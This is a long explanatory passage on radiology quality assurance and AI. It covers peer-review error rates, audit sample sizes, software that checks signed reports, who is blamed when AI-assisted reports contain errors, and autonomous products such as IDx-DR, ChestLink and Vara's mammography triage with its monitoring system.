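| Score | Meaning | Unlikely to matter to the patient (a) | Likely to matter (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agrees with the report | – | – |
| 2 | Understandable miss | A 5 mm pneumothorax on an overexposed portable X-ray | A subtle early lung cancer on CT, seen in retrospect |
| 3 | Most radiologists should get this right | A 3 cm thyroid mass on a chest CT | A skin fold mistaken for a pneumothorax in a newborn, who then gets a chest tube |

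The software holds any score of 2b or higher until the department's chair or quality committee reviews the case. The committee can change the score before the practice sends it to the College. The College then produces summaries for the practice and for each radiologist, which the practice can break down by type of scan.

O'Keeffe, Davis and Siminoski (2013), in *A workstation-integrated peer review quality assurance program*, tested a similar system at outpatient clinics in Alberta and compared their results with earlier ones, including those of Jackson (2009) and Swanson (2012). The studies used an older scale on which 4 was the worst score, and some adapted it.

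| Study | Any discrepancy (scores 2 to 4) | Scores of 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Siegle, 1998 | 4.4% | 3.0% |
| Borgstede, 2004 | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Soffa, 2004 | 3.5% | Not available |
| Jackson, 2009 | 2.9% | 0.4% |
| Swanson, 2012 | 3.8% | 0.2% |
| O'Keeffe and colleagues, 2013 | 0.7% | 0.6% |

Researchers often call scores of 3 or 4 on this scale "clinically significant", but the scores measure how obvious the finding was. In Alberta, findings with these scores included an old spinal fracture and a small cyst in the pancreas.

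### Why internal review finds so few errors

External reviewers find many more errors than internal reviewers. In *Image Interpretation Discrepancy Rates Measured by External Peer Review*, Merritt and Baram-Clothier (2013) describe reviews of more than 12,600 interpretations by 42 radiologists. Experienced academic radiologists re-read 200 to 300 randomly chosen cases per radiologist and found significant errors in 3.5%, up to ten times the rate from RADPEER. The foundation that published this result conducts external reviews, so it has an interest in the comparison, and the two reviews use different scales. Still, there are good reasons to think internal review misses many errors.

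In peer review, radiologists grade people they work with. In a survey of more than 300 practices covered by Radiology Business, 35% of respondents said they felt awkward evaluating senior colleagues, and 56% worried that lawyers could obtain the reviews for malpractice suits. About 31% said their practices underreported significant discrepancies, while 44% said they did not.

Reviewers can also avoid difficult cases. RADPEER assumes that radiologists will score every suitable earlier study, but O'Keeffe and colleagues write that busy radiologists often don't, and that they probably skip the most complex ones. The Alberta software assigned cases at random to prevent this, yet reviewers still left 24% of them undone, and one reviewer completed only 75 of 288.

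Knowing what happened to the patient has the opposite effect, because it makes a miss look more obvious than it was. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a study of earlier mammograms from women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Reviewers saw signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms when they read them blind, and on 75% when they knew about the later findings. The radiologist reading the man's CT scan is like the reviewers who knew, since the scan shows her where to look on the old X-ray.

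Reviewers also disagree about scores. In *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings*, 21 specialists scored the same cases with RADPEER. Their agreement was 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the choice to whether a case needed further review raised agreement only to 0.20.

Two radiologists can agree and both be wrong. Suppose 100 abnormal scans go through peer review. The first radiologist missed the abnormality on 30 of them, and the reviewer, working independently, also misses 30% of abnormalities. She will notice 21 of the 30 errors and record the other nine as agreement. If both radiologists tend to miss the same faint findings, she will notice fewer.

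### From scores to peer learning

Many departments have moved to peer learning, in which radiologists submit instructive cases, including impressive catches, and discuss them as a group without scoring anyone. An official of the College explains in *Bringing Peer Learning to Accreditation* that after nearly 20 years, score-based review had not been shown to measure radiologists' performance validly or improve it much.

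The College now accepts either approach from facilities that want its accreditation. A facility that chooses peer learning must commit in writing not to use the content of the discussions to evaluate individual radiologists. Each year the facility documents how many cases radiologists submitted, how many radiologists met their participation targets and what improvements followed.

A good argument for this separation is that radiologists who expect punishment hide their errors, so nobody can learn from them. In *Optimizing Professional Practice Evaluation to Enable a Nonpunitive Learning Health System Approach*, Sandborg, Hartman and colleagues (2020) write that departments switching to peer learning have seen more errors reported, and that the old scores very rarely identified a poorly performing radiologist.

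However, peer learning can't produce an error rate, because the cases aren't a random sample. If radiologists submit 50 misses one year and 100 the next, they may be missing more or submitting a larger share of their misses. A department could meet every target without knowing whether one of its radiologists had stopped checking AI drafts.

Someone therefore still has to evaluate individuals. At the children's hospital where Sandborg and colleagues work, separate committees handle concerns about the competence or behavior of doctors in all specialties. They conduct about ten reviews a year, compared with 207 reviews of cases for learning. But these committees depend on somebody raising a concern, and when a signer misses what the AI missed, others may have no reason to raise one. The College plans to combine peer review and peer learning in a successor program, RADPEER QI.

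### How many reports an audit needs

A random audit can measure an error rate, but errors are rare enough that it needs a large sample. Suppose a department introduces draft-report AI and wants to know whether the share of signed reports with an error has risen from 3% to 4%. It re-reads a random sample from before the change and another from after it. The standard formula for the number of reports in each sample is:

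n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, 0.03 and 0.04. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% if the error rate has not changed, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting a real rise of this size. The formula gives about 5,300 re-read reports in each period. At five minutes per report, re-reading both samples would take about 880 hours.

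If the department re-reads 3% of its reports, it must sign about 176,600 in each period to supply the sample. A practice that reads six million studies a year signs that many in 11 days. One radiologist signing 100 reports a day, 220 days a year, would need eight years.

Other changes to the example matter even more:

| Change the audit should detect | Re-read reports per period |
|---|---|
| 3% to 6% | About 750 |
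| 3% to 4% | About 5,300 |
| 0.3% to 0.4% | About 55,000 |

The last row shows that the same rise becomes ten times harder to detect if reviewers record only a tenth of the errors.

Small samples also make it risky to rank radiologists. The 42 in the external review had error rates from less than 1% to more than 7%. Even if all of them had a true rate of 3.5%, chance would spread their results from roughly 1% to 6% in samples of 250 cases.

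A one-point rise in the error rate of signed reports is worth measuring because it can reflect a large change in how well radiologists check drafts. Suppose 5% of drafts contain an error and radiologists add none of their own. If they catch 40% of the errors, 3% of signed reports are wrong. If the share they catch falls by half, to 20%, the error rate rises by only one point, to 4%.

### Software that checks signed reports

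AI can reduce the work of an audit by choosing which reports a human should re-read. For example, in *Artificial intelligence assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues used one program to examine the X-rays and another to extract the findings from the signed reports, then compared the results. According to the European Society of Radiology's *AI-assisted double reading system able to identify missed findings on chest radiographs*, they confirmed clinically relevant misses in 0.1% of 25,104 X-rays, mostly lung nodules, pneumothoraces and consolidations (areas where fluid or other material fills the lung).

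That is about 25 patients whose doctors might not otherwise have known. But the 0.1% is a minimum, because it leaves out errors the software also missed. It doesn't show that radiologists are 30 times more accurate than the 3–5% figure suggests.

Health Imaging's *Might AI automation improve peer review?* describes a similar check of 2,573 CT scans for one type of suspicious lesion. The software flagged 136 scans, and radiologists confirmed 13 misses. They reviewed about ten scans for each miss they found, compared with at least 66 without the software. In another Radiology Business article, a practice that performs six million examinations a year reports that AI finds an average of 40 overlooked pulmonary embolisms a month, which go to its quality committee. The practice doesn't say how many embolisms its radiologists reported correctly, so readers can't calculate a miss rate.

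Other programs read only the text. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* (2026), 4.6% of 95,582 real reports contained at least one confirmed error. The similarity to the 3–5% figure is a coincidence, because the language models checked the wording of reports, whereas the older studies compared radiologists' interpretations of images.

Text checkers also raise many false alarms, because most reports contain no errors. Suppose 46 of 1,000 reports contain an error, and a program flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest. It will flag about 41 reports correctly and 48 wrongly. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multi-Pass LLM Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) more than doubled the share of flags that were correct by having a language model check reports in three passes.

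In *Multi-Agent AI System for Radiology Report Structuring and Quality Assurance* (2026), a language model flagged 14.1% of 638 reports, with rates for individual radiologists from 4.8% to 27.5%. These rates are a weak basis for comparing radiologists because the study included at least 14 of them, so each contributed only a few dozen reports on average. Most flags concerned mismatches within the text, such as a conclusion that didn't fit the findings, and the model rated only six reports as having a critical problem.

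### Edit logs and circular comparisons

When AI drafts the report, the software can also store the draft and compare it with the signed text. Nina Kottler of Mosaic Clinical Technologies suggested to Knowable Magazine that practices monitor how often each radiologist accepts the AI's results. If a program is right 95% of the time and a radiologist accepts 99 results out of 100, she said, somebody should talk to that radiologist. About five of those 100 results are wrong, and the radiologist rejected at most one of them.

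An acceptance rate of 95% would prove much less, because the radiologist might have rejected five correct results out of 100 and accepted all the wrong ones. Edits are ambiguous too, because the image may not support them. *RADAR* (2026), a benchmark for software that reviews reports on 3D scans, notes that earlier research on report errors rarely tested for this.

Combining the log with a blind audit would be more informative. Suppose radiologists correct 40 real errors in 1,000 drafts, and independent readers find another 10 in the signed reports. The radiologists would have caught 40 of 50 known errors, or 80%. The true share is probably lower, since the independent readers will have missed some errors too.

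The audit has to be independent of the AI that the signer used. In the interviews for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, a fairly common way to monitor AI was to compare its results with radiologists' reports. This works if the radiologists hadn't seen the AI results, but if they had, automation bias can make the software look better than it is. Suppose a program misses 100 cancers. Radiologists would catch 71 of them at the Nottingham readers' unaided rate, but only 39 at those readers' rate with AI. Because the comparison reveals only the misses that radiologists catch, the program would appear to have improved when it still misses 100 cancers and more patients leave with an undetected cancer.

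The reverse comparison, grading radiologists against the AI program they use, is just as misleading. A radiologist who copies every AI suggestion gets a perfect score, and one who corrects the program's mistakes appears to be making errors. Grading with another company's program would help only where the two programs make different mistakes.

The Northwestern study of AI-drafted X-ray reports used a better method, a blind comparison of 400 reports written with AI drafts and 400 written without them. Huang and colleagues also hid the radiologist's name from the raters, and nobody rated their own work. But the samples were so small that, if the raters had simply marked each report right or wrong, the error rate would have had to rise from 3% to more than 7% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

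## Whether the signing radiologist is blamed without having control

Many errors in signed reports are never discovered. When one harms a patient, the signature identifies the radiologist as the person to blame, even if the error began in the software and the radiologist had little chance of catching it.

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the technology. She is writing about public blame, though she thinks it can influence legal liability.

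### Elish's accidents

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had jammed open. The operators couldn't read the water level directly and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded the reactor had too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the core melted. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times blamed "human error" in a headline. Elish points out that managers had ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners.

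In 2009 ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed control to two junior pilots who were more used to monitoring automation than to flying by hand. One of them raised the nose and stalled the plane. The plane's angle became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. The warning came back whenever the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response to the stall. All 228 people aboard died. American news coverage focused on the pilots, although Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors.

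Elish traces part of this blame to the way regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover goes wrong, only the pilot can have failed. Similarly, a radiology detection program can miss a nodule and still work as labeled. Its device category leaves the complete review to the radiologist, so if a nodule goes unreported, on paper only she has failed.

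Elish's most recent case is harder to judge. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide, according to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026). But the driver was looking down, possibly at a streamed show. *What's my role?* (2024) blames her for failing to watch the road, but also notes that Uber failed to monitor her attention because it underestimated how much people relax when automation usually works. An operator in a moral crumple zone may therefore have made a real mistake, and the problem is that it distracts attention from the mistakes of everyone else involved.

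People who lack control over a machine aren't always blamed when it causes harm. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses while its display showed operators that it had delivered no dose. By the time the public heard about the accidents, investigators had traced them to the manufacturer's software after months of work.

### Four questions about the signer

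Elish doesn't offer a formal test, but her cases suggest four questions to ask about a radiologist who has signed a report containing an error:

1. Could she have detected the error?
2. Did she have time to?
3. Could she reject the AI suggestion or get the software changed?
4. Did people blame her anyway?

If they blamed the radiologist and the answer to any of the first three questions is no, she is at least partly in a moral crumple zone.

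The freedom to reject an AI's suggestion is of little use to a radiologist who would usually be wrong to reject it. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyzes an operator whose alarm system is so much better than he is that his best policy is always to obey it. His causal responsibility for the outcome is then zero, though the law may still hold him fully responsible.

Suppose that when a radiologist suspects a nodule and the program doesn't, the program is right nine times in ten. If she overrules it every time, she sends nine people for unnecessary CT scans for every nodule she finds. That is worthwhile if missing a nodule is more than nine times as bad as an unnecessary scan. Otherwise she should always follow the program, and her signature adds nothing to those decisions.

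The answers differ greatly for three radiologists who would all sign in the same place.

| Question | Sees AI marks after reading | Edits AI drafts under a quota | Named on studies nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could she detect the error? | Yes, about as well as without AI | Invented findings, often; omissions, only by searching the whole image | No |
| Did she have time? | Yes | Depends on the quota | No |
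| Could she reject the suggestion or change the software? | Can reject any mark | Can reject any sentence, but not the quota | No |
| Would people blame her? | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Moral crumple zone? | No, for her own misses | Partly | Yes |

The first radiologist works like those in the German PRAIM study, who often rejected the software's safety-net alerts. She also seems to get roughly the blame she would get without AI. In a mock-juror study, 53% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan first without AI and then with it, compared with 56.3% when no AI was involved, according to AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* But she has little power to get the software changed. A speaker quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *What's the follow-up when radiologists reject AI findings?* argued that vendors should let radiologists report faults case by case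 within their normal workflow.

The second radiologist has the same formal authority but less opportunity to use it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) notes that radiologists reading head CT scans may accept, ignore or override AI output, but lists turnaround targets and outsourcing policies among the constraints on their work. If checking a chest X-ray and its draft properly takes two minutes, she can check 240 in an eight-hour shift. A quota of 300 leaves her 96 seconds for each, so she must either hurry every check or leave one study in five unchecked. A radiologist who reads 300 studies to earn more has more control than one whose employer requires that number.

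The third radiologist is still mostly hypothetical. *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist* (2026) compares three predictions for 2035. In one, AI reads routine scans autonomously and humans audit the results. In all three, radiologists remain accountable. Suppose software reports 1,000 X-rays a day and a radiologist audits 20 chosen at random. If the software misses a nodule on one of the 1,000, there is a 98% chance that she never saw that image. It would be fair to hold her accountable for how she runs the audit, but not for the missed nodule.

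### Whom people hold responsible

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, apply Elish's argument to medicine. They fear that doctors who merely approve AI recommendations will absorb liability as a heat sink absorbs a machine's unwanted heat. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust in Bradford, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest. In England, suing a doctor is easier than proving that software was defective. The hospital, as the doctor's employer, usually pays the damages, but only after the doctor is found negligent, so the doctor can still be blamed.

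They worried less about most radiology software, because it points out areas of the image and possible diagnoses and leaves the report to the radiologist. AI that drafts the report removes much of that distinction.

Many radiologists expect to be responsible for AI output. *Impact of AI on radiology* (Zanardo, Visser and colleagues, 2024) repeated a 2018 European Society of Radiology survey on legal responsibility. It found that 44.6% of respondents expected radiologists to be responsible, 36.9% expected shared responsibility, and 11.9% chose the developers. The first two figures were both 41% in 2018, and chance could explain the changes. Only 2% of the people invited responded, and about four in ten respondents weren't qualified radiologists. The survey asked who will take responsibility, so someone who considers the arrangement unfair could still have answered "radiologists".

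Other clinicians give similar answers. In *A Pilot Study of Junior Medical Officers in Sydney, Australia*, 38% of the junior doctors held the clinician solely responsible when AI contributed to harm, and another 48% held the clinician partly responsible. None held the developer solely responsible. One participant in *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* said an error is "always on the radiologist, not on the AI".

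Patients are more inclined to spread the responsibility. *Patients' Perceptions and Attitudes to the Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2021 survey of women in a breast screening program, in which about 52% held developers and radiologists jointly responsible for AI errors, but 94% wanted a radiologist always to read the mammogram. In *Patient perceptions and attitudes towards the use of artificial intelligence*, 66% of more than 1,500 breast clinic patients preferred a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. A possible reason for this preference comes from a Swedish interview study, *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, in which women could forgive a radiologist for missing a cancer because people make mistakes, but most expected technology not to make them.

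In *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants held a hospital more responsible, and were more likely to say they would complain or sue, when AI had been involved in the harm than when a physician had acted alone. This reaction was weaker when a physician had worked interactively with the AI. Participants may have shifted some blame from the hospital to the physician, as Elish's argument predicts, or they may have thought that a hospital that kept a physician involved had taken more care.

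### The case for holding the signer responsible

Radiologists are highly trained and well paid, and they know that signing a report makes them responsible for it. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) argues that AI creates no special gap in responsibility. Doctors often act without being sure what is causing a patient's symptoms or whether a drug will work, and they are still responsible for their decisions. On this view, the designer is responsible for how the AI performs, and the doctor is responsible for acting on its output, even when the AI behaves unexpectedly.

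This argument is persuasive for the first radiologist, who has made her own judgment about the image, but less so for the second. A doctor who prescribes a drug with uncertain effects can watch how the patient responds, but a draft that leaves out a nodule gives the radiologist no sign that anything is wrong. Her training and pay are good reasons to expect her to search carefully, but they don't give her time to do so.

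In *From resistance to reliance*, Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists in Amsterdam and Zurich, 15 of whom wanted to retain human oversight. Many compared AI to a CT or MRI scanner, which they can use without understanding all the physics as long as they can recognize when something has gone wrong. Seven also worried that radiologists would rely too much on AI, which would make its failures harder to recognize.

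Another argument for the signature is that it keeps someone involved who cares about the result. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) argues that AI systems have no motivation and can't take on obligations to a patient the way a doctor does. Some evidence suggests that responsibility makes doctors check. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases. They raised only one minor concern, but felt they had to review every report in full because a mistake could harm a patient, which limited how much time the drafts could save. A physician with a quota might feel the same duty but be unable to fulfill it.

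Seth warns that without a signer, it may be unclear who is accountable, and patients already worry about this. *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* found that patients don't know whether developers, hospitals or clinicians would be accountable for an AI error. Some respondents to a Welsh survey, *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, feared that clinicians would start blaming AI for their own mistakes.

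That fear would be reasonable if a rule excused signers whenever AI was involved. But patients could also get an explanation and compensation from a hospital, if the law required it to answer for its software. From the third radiologist's name, patients get little beyond someone to sue, because she can't explain a decision she didn't make.

### Matching blame to control

One proposal is to hold hospitals directly responsible. Lawton and colleagues suggest that a system-based model of negligence might be better for patients and clinicians than one that starts with an individual's fault. A hospital chooses the software and trains the staff, so it controls much that the signing radiologist can't. In the US, however, many radiologists work for independent practices that set their workload, and hospital liability alone would not hold those practices responsible for it.

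Others want AI companies to pay more. *The ethical adoption of artificial intelligence in radiology* suggests a fund, financed by these companies, that would pay patients fixed amounts for proven harm. Patients would get their money sooner and have less need to sue. But if every company contributed the same amount, careless companies would pay no more than careful ones, so contributions should rise with the harm each company's software causes.

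A third approach, which *AI in Cardiac Imaging* attributes to the Canadian Association of Radiologists, ties liability to how autonomous the software is. The clinician is liable when the software assists, and liability shifts toward the maker as the software becomes more autonomous, provided the clinician used it exactly as intended. This would help the third radiologist but not the second, whose drafting tool counts as assistance however little time she has to check it.

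*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* recommends that clinicians and software companies agree on how to share responsibility before anyone uses the software. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward with traditional Chinese medicine* describes a written allocation of this kind at a hospital in Shenzhen. Under it, developers are liable for proven design flaws, inadequate training data and known errors they fail to correct. The hospital is responsible for deployment, staff training and audit logs. Clinicians keep ultimate responsibility for the decision, and if both the clinician and the AI were wrong, liability is divided case by case in a review.

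The Shenzhen rules are unusually specific, but they make a clinician liable for harm caused by overriding a correct AI recommendation. An unsure clinician could protect herself by agreeing with the AI, as long as she completed the required checks. The published allocation of liability doesn't mention how many cases a clinician must handle.

That omission matters because workload and software settings can cause errors that look like individual failures. Suppose a screening program raises the threshold at which its AI marks findings, to reduce false alarms, and the AI misses 180 of 1,000 cancers instead of 150. If radiologists catch 39% of the AI's misses, about 18 more cancers go undetected. Each would look like one radiologist's oversight, even though no radiologist had become less careful.

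*A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* separates clinicians' duties from those of hospitals and vendors, and finds all of them poorly specified. A more specific rule could require whoever sets the threshold to record the choice and the number of extra misses they expect from it. It could also require whoever sets the quota to show, using planted errors, that radiologists still catch mistakes at that speed. If they couldn't, a court could presume that the organization, rather than the signer, was at fault for a missed finding. The rule would have to cover pay as well as formal quotas, or a practice could drop its quota and get the same speed by paying radiologists for each study they sign.

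## Where AI reports scans without a radiologist

Regulators in the US and Europe have allowed a few AI products to report some images without a radiologist, so there is no signing radiologist to blame for a mistake. Someone still has to decide which images the software may report alone, notice if it starts to fail, and compensate any patient it harms.

### IDx-DR: one eye disease in primary care

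IDx-DR checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes that can eventually lead to blindness. The FDA permitted its sale on April 11, 2018. According to Jones Day's *FDA Permits Marketing of First Autonomous Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Device* (2018), no specialist has to review the results, so primary care clinics can use it.

The FDA's decision summary, which Innolitics' *IDx-DR* reproduces, limits the product to one model of camera and to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. The program returns one of three results:

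- *More than mild retinopathy detected.* The clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist immediately.
- *Not detected.* The clinic should encourage the patient to repeat the test at a later date.
- *Insufficient quality.* The program gives feedback so that the operator can take better photographs. If it still produces no result, the patient should see a specialist, because a cataract or serious retinopathy may be spoiling the image.

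A specialist should see everyone with a positive result or unusable photographs. The software makes the final decision only for patients it clears, and only about one disease. Its label warns that it doesn't check for glaucoma, which people with diabetes may be more likely to develop.

The company tested IDx-DR at 10 primary care sites. The operators had never photographed eyes before and received four hours of training. Among 819 patients with usable results, the program detected 173 of the 198 who had the disease, a sensitivity of 87.4%, and its specificity was 89.5%. The targets set in advance were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

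Suppose a clinic gets good photographs of 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. At those rates, the program would find about 87 of them, miss 13, and send about 95 patients without the disease to a specialist. Missing those 13 would be hard to defend if a specialist would otherwise have examined everyone, but easier to accept if the patients would otherwise have had no eye examination.

Works in Progress reports that the program's maker, Digital Diagnostics, will reimburse a clinic for damages caused by misclassifications if the clinic followed the label exactly. If a nurse tests a patient who already has a retinopathy diagnosis, the clinic may lose that protection. In effect, the clinic is responsible for the steps it controls, choosing suitable patients and taking good photographs, and the company is responsible for the interpretation.

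The indemnity protects the clinic but not the patient, who may still struggle to prove that a program known to miss about one case in eight is defective. The company, which now calls the product LumineticsCore, presents liability as part of its role. Digital Diagnostics' *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations* says that, under the American Medical Association's policy, responsibility for managing liability distinguishes autonomous AI.

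### ChestLink: normal chest X-rays

In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the first European certificate for software that reports chest X-rays on its own, a product called ChestLink. Medical devices need a CE mark to be sold in the EU, and an independent organization called a notified body generally has to assess all but the lowest-risk devices first. ChestLink is in class IIb, the second-highest of four risk classes.

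ChestLink can report only that an X-ray is normal. It does this only for upright, frontal X-rays of adults (Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues, 2022, *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*). A radiologist reads any X-ray that the program does not classify as normal with high confidence.

A study in Oulu, Finland, tested an AI system on 9,579 chest X-rays from primary care patients. The system cleared 1,701 as normal, but two radiologists later found a potentially significant abnormality on nine of those. Four showed a slightly enlarged heart, four had faint opacities that might have been pneumonia, and one showed a little fluid around the lung. The system's sensitivity was 99.8%.

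That figure depends on what counts as an abnormality. The original reports had mentioned something abnormal on 156 of the cleared X-rays, but the two radiologists dismissed 147 of these findings as insignificant or wrong. The dismissed findings included healed rib fractures and anything visible only on a side view, which the program couldn't yet analyze. If all 156 had counted as misses, sensitivity would have been about 97%. Both radiologists were among the study's authors, as was an Oxipit employee.

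Plesner, Müller and colleagues, in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested the same product, which AuntMinnie identifies as ChestLink, on X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. ChestLink flagged 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, while the radiologists' original reports had identified 72.3%. This comparison overstates the software's advantage because it flagged 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays, and a program that flagged all of them would have scored 100% without saving any work. Of the 130 X-rays that ChestLink cleared, ten were abnormal, one of them critically.

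Plesner's group later tested another company's tool. Its rate of critical misses was equal to or lower than that of radiologists, according to RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-Rays*. But the AI's mistakes were often more serious for the patient. Plesner told HCPLive that this was probably because radiologists consider the patient's clinical situation and AI does not. He concluded that software has to be more sensitive than a radiologist before it reports X-rays as normal on its own.

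How much work ChestLink saves depends on how healthy the patients are. The figures for the three customers in this table come from Oxipit's *ChestLink benefits in preventive health check automation* and two other case studies on the company's website.

| Where | Patients | Share of chest X-rays ChestLink cleared or could clear | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Danish hospitals | Emergency patients, inpatients and outpatients | 8% | Test on past X-rays |
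| Leiden, Netherlands | Patients at a university hospital | 15–20% | In use, but a physician validates the results |
| Oulu, Finland | Primary care | 18% | Test on past X-rays |
| Kaunas, Lithuania | All patients at a city clinic | 26% | In use for preventive checks |
| Vilnius, Lithuania | People having occupational health checks | About 80% | In use for these checks |

At the Vilnius clinic, the examining physician acts on ChestLink's result without waiting for a radiologist. Oxipit says payment rules still require a radiologist to sign every report. A signature added after the patient has gone home meets the payment rules but comes too late to prevent a mistake.

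The hospital in Leiden hasn't allowed ChestLink to report scans alone. According to the Oxipit case study, a physician must validate a diagnostic result before it reaches the patient or the referring doctor. The hospital is still working out rules for overriding the software, keeping audit logs and insuring against errors.

Britain prohibits autonomous reporting. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, explain that British radiation rules require a human to be the final signatory. The rules also define a report as an evaluation that takes the patient's circumstances into account. For example, a lifelong smoker who is coughing and losing weight may need a CT scan even if his chest X-ray is normal.

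Sectra, a larger Swedish firm that sells imaging software to hospitals, completed its purchase of Oxipit, the maker of ChestLink, in April 2026 (Sectra, 2026). When it announced the deal, the company said it would seek approval in more countries (Sectra, 2026).

The wider evidence on such software is uneven. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies, only two of them prospective, and concluded that the technology was ready for clinical use. In one Indian study, the software cleared 99.8% of about a million X-rays but missed a third of the abnormal ones. In their own study of 575,549 preventive X-rays, the reviewers reported 290 misses and no false alarms. Those figures can be right only if 45% of the X-rays were abnormal, but the reviewers put the usual share at 1% to 20%.

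### Vara: clearly normal mammograms

On September 2, 2026, Vara (2026), the company whose software the German PRAIM study used, announced a class IIb certificate for "autonomous triage" in organized breast screening. The certificate allows the AI to report mammograms it classifies as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist must read all remaining mammograms. The certificate doesn't cover women with symptoms, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*. AuntMinnieEurope's *Vara granted CE mark for AI breast imaging software* reported the software's earlier approval as an independent second reader.

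Vara attributes the new certificate partly to a monitoring system called ATMON, which works in four steps:

1. It sets an operating point for each site, which determines how confident the AI must be before it reports a mammogram as normal.
2. It tracks changes in the site's mammography equipment, because a new machine may produce images that the AI scores differently. It also checks that the software is running properly.
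3. It follows daily performance signals and the site's cancer detection and recall rates.
4. If any of these measurements goes outside set limits, radiologists at that site go back to reading every mammogram.

Some of these signals appear much faster than others. Suppose a site screens 20,000 women a year, or about 80 each working day, and normally finds ten cancers a month. If a new machine made the AI clear 70% of mammograms instead of 57%, the change would probably show within days. But if a fault made the AI clear one cancer in five without changing the overall share of mammograms it clears, the site would find eight cancers a month instead of ten. Monthly numbers vary by about three through chance, so the site would need roughly a year and a half of data for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. By then, the AI would have wrongly cleared about 36 women with cancer.

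In a post on Vara's website, its chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares the arrangement to an autopilot. ATMON signals when radiologists should take back control, as pilots do for takeoff and landing. Radiologists would have more time to respond than the crew of Air France Flight 447, but there might not be enough of them. Suppose the AI clears 570 of 1,000 mammograms and two radiologists read each of the rest, which makes 860 readings. If ATMON returned the site to full double reading, the radiologists would have 2,000 readings to do. A program that adopted the AI because it was short of radiologists might be unable to handle that many.

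Vara cites PRAIM as important evidence for the certificate, but The Next Web points out that PRAIM tested AI-supported reading. Radiologists still read the mammograms that the AI had tagged normal, and they found 45 cancers among those 262,055 women. If the AI had reported these mammograms alone, with the same threshold, the program would have missed all 45, which is about one in 5,800 women and less than 2% of the cancers found in the study. This estimate is encouraging, but it leaves out cancers that the radiologists also missed. A trial of the autonomous mode would have to follow the women the AI cleared and count their interval cancers.

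No screening program has to adopt autonomous triage, and some countries' guidelines don't permit it. Muff doesn't expect any program to start using it immediately. Vara doesn't explain in its announcement who would compensate a woman whose cancer the AI missed.

### The EU's human-oversight rule

Muff writes that the EU AI Act requires a human to stay "on the loop" for high-risk uses. This person supervises the system and can step in, but doesn't approve each result as a human "in the loop" would. Article 14 of the Act requires makers to design high-risk AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it.

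The article doesn't generally require a person to check every result, but it does require two people to confirm a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. Its drafters therefore knew how to require case-by-case checks. A system like ATMON could plausibly satisfy the article if trained staff understand its warnings and have the authority to act on them. It would be harder to argue that a system had human oversight if it only switched itself off with nobody watching.

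The duty doesn't apply to AI in medical devices yet. The Next Web reports that the EU has postponed it to August 2, 2028. The Leiden case study cites both Dutch medical law and the AI Act as reasons why a physician must validate ChestLink's results, but until that date the obligation presumably comes from Dutch law.

### The argument among radiologists

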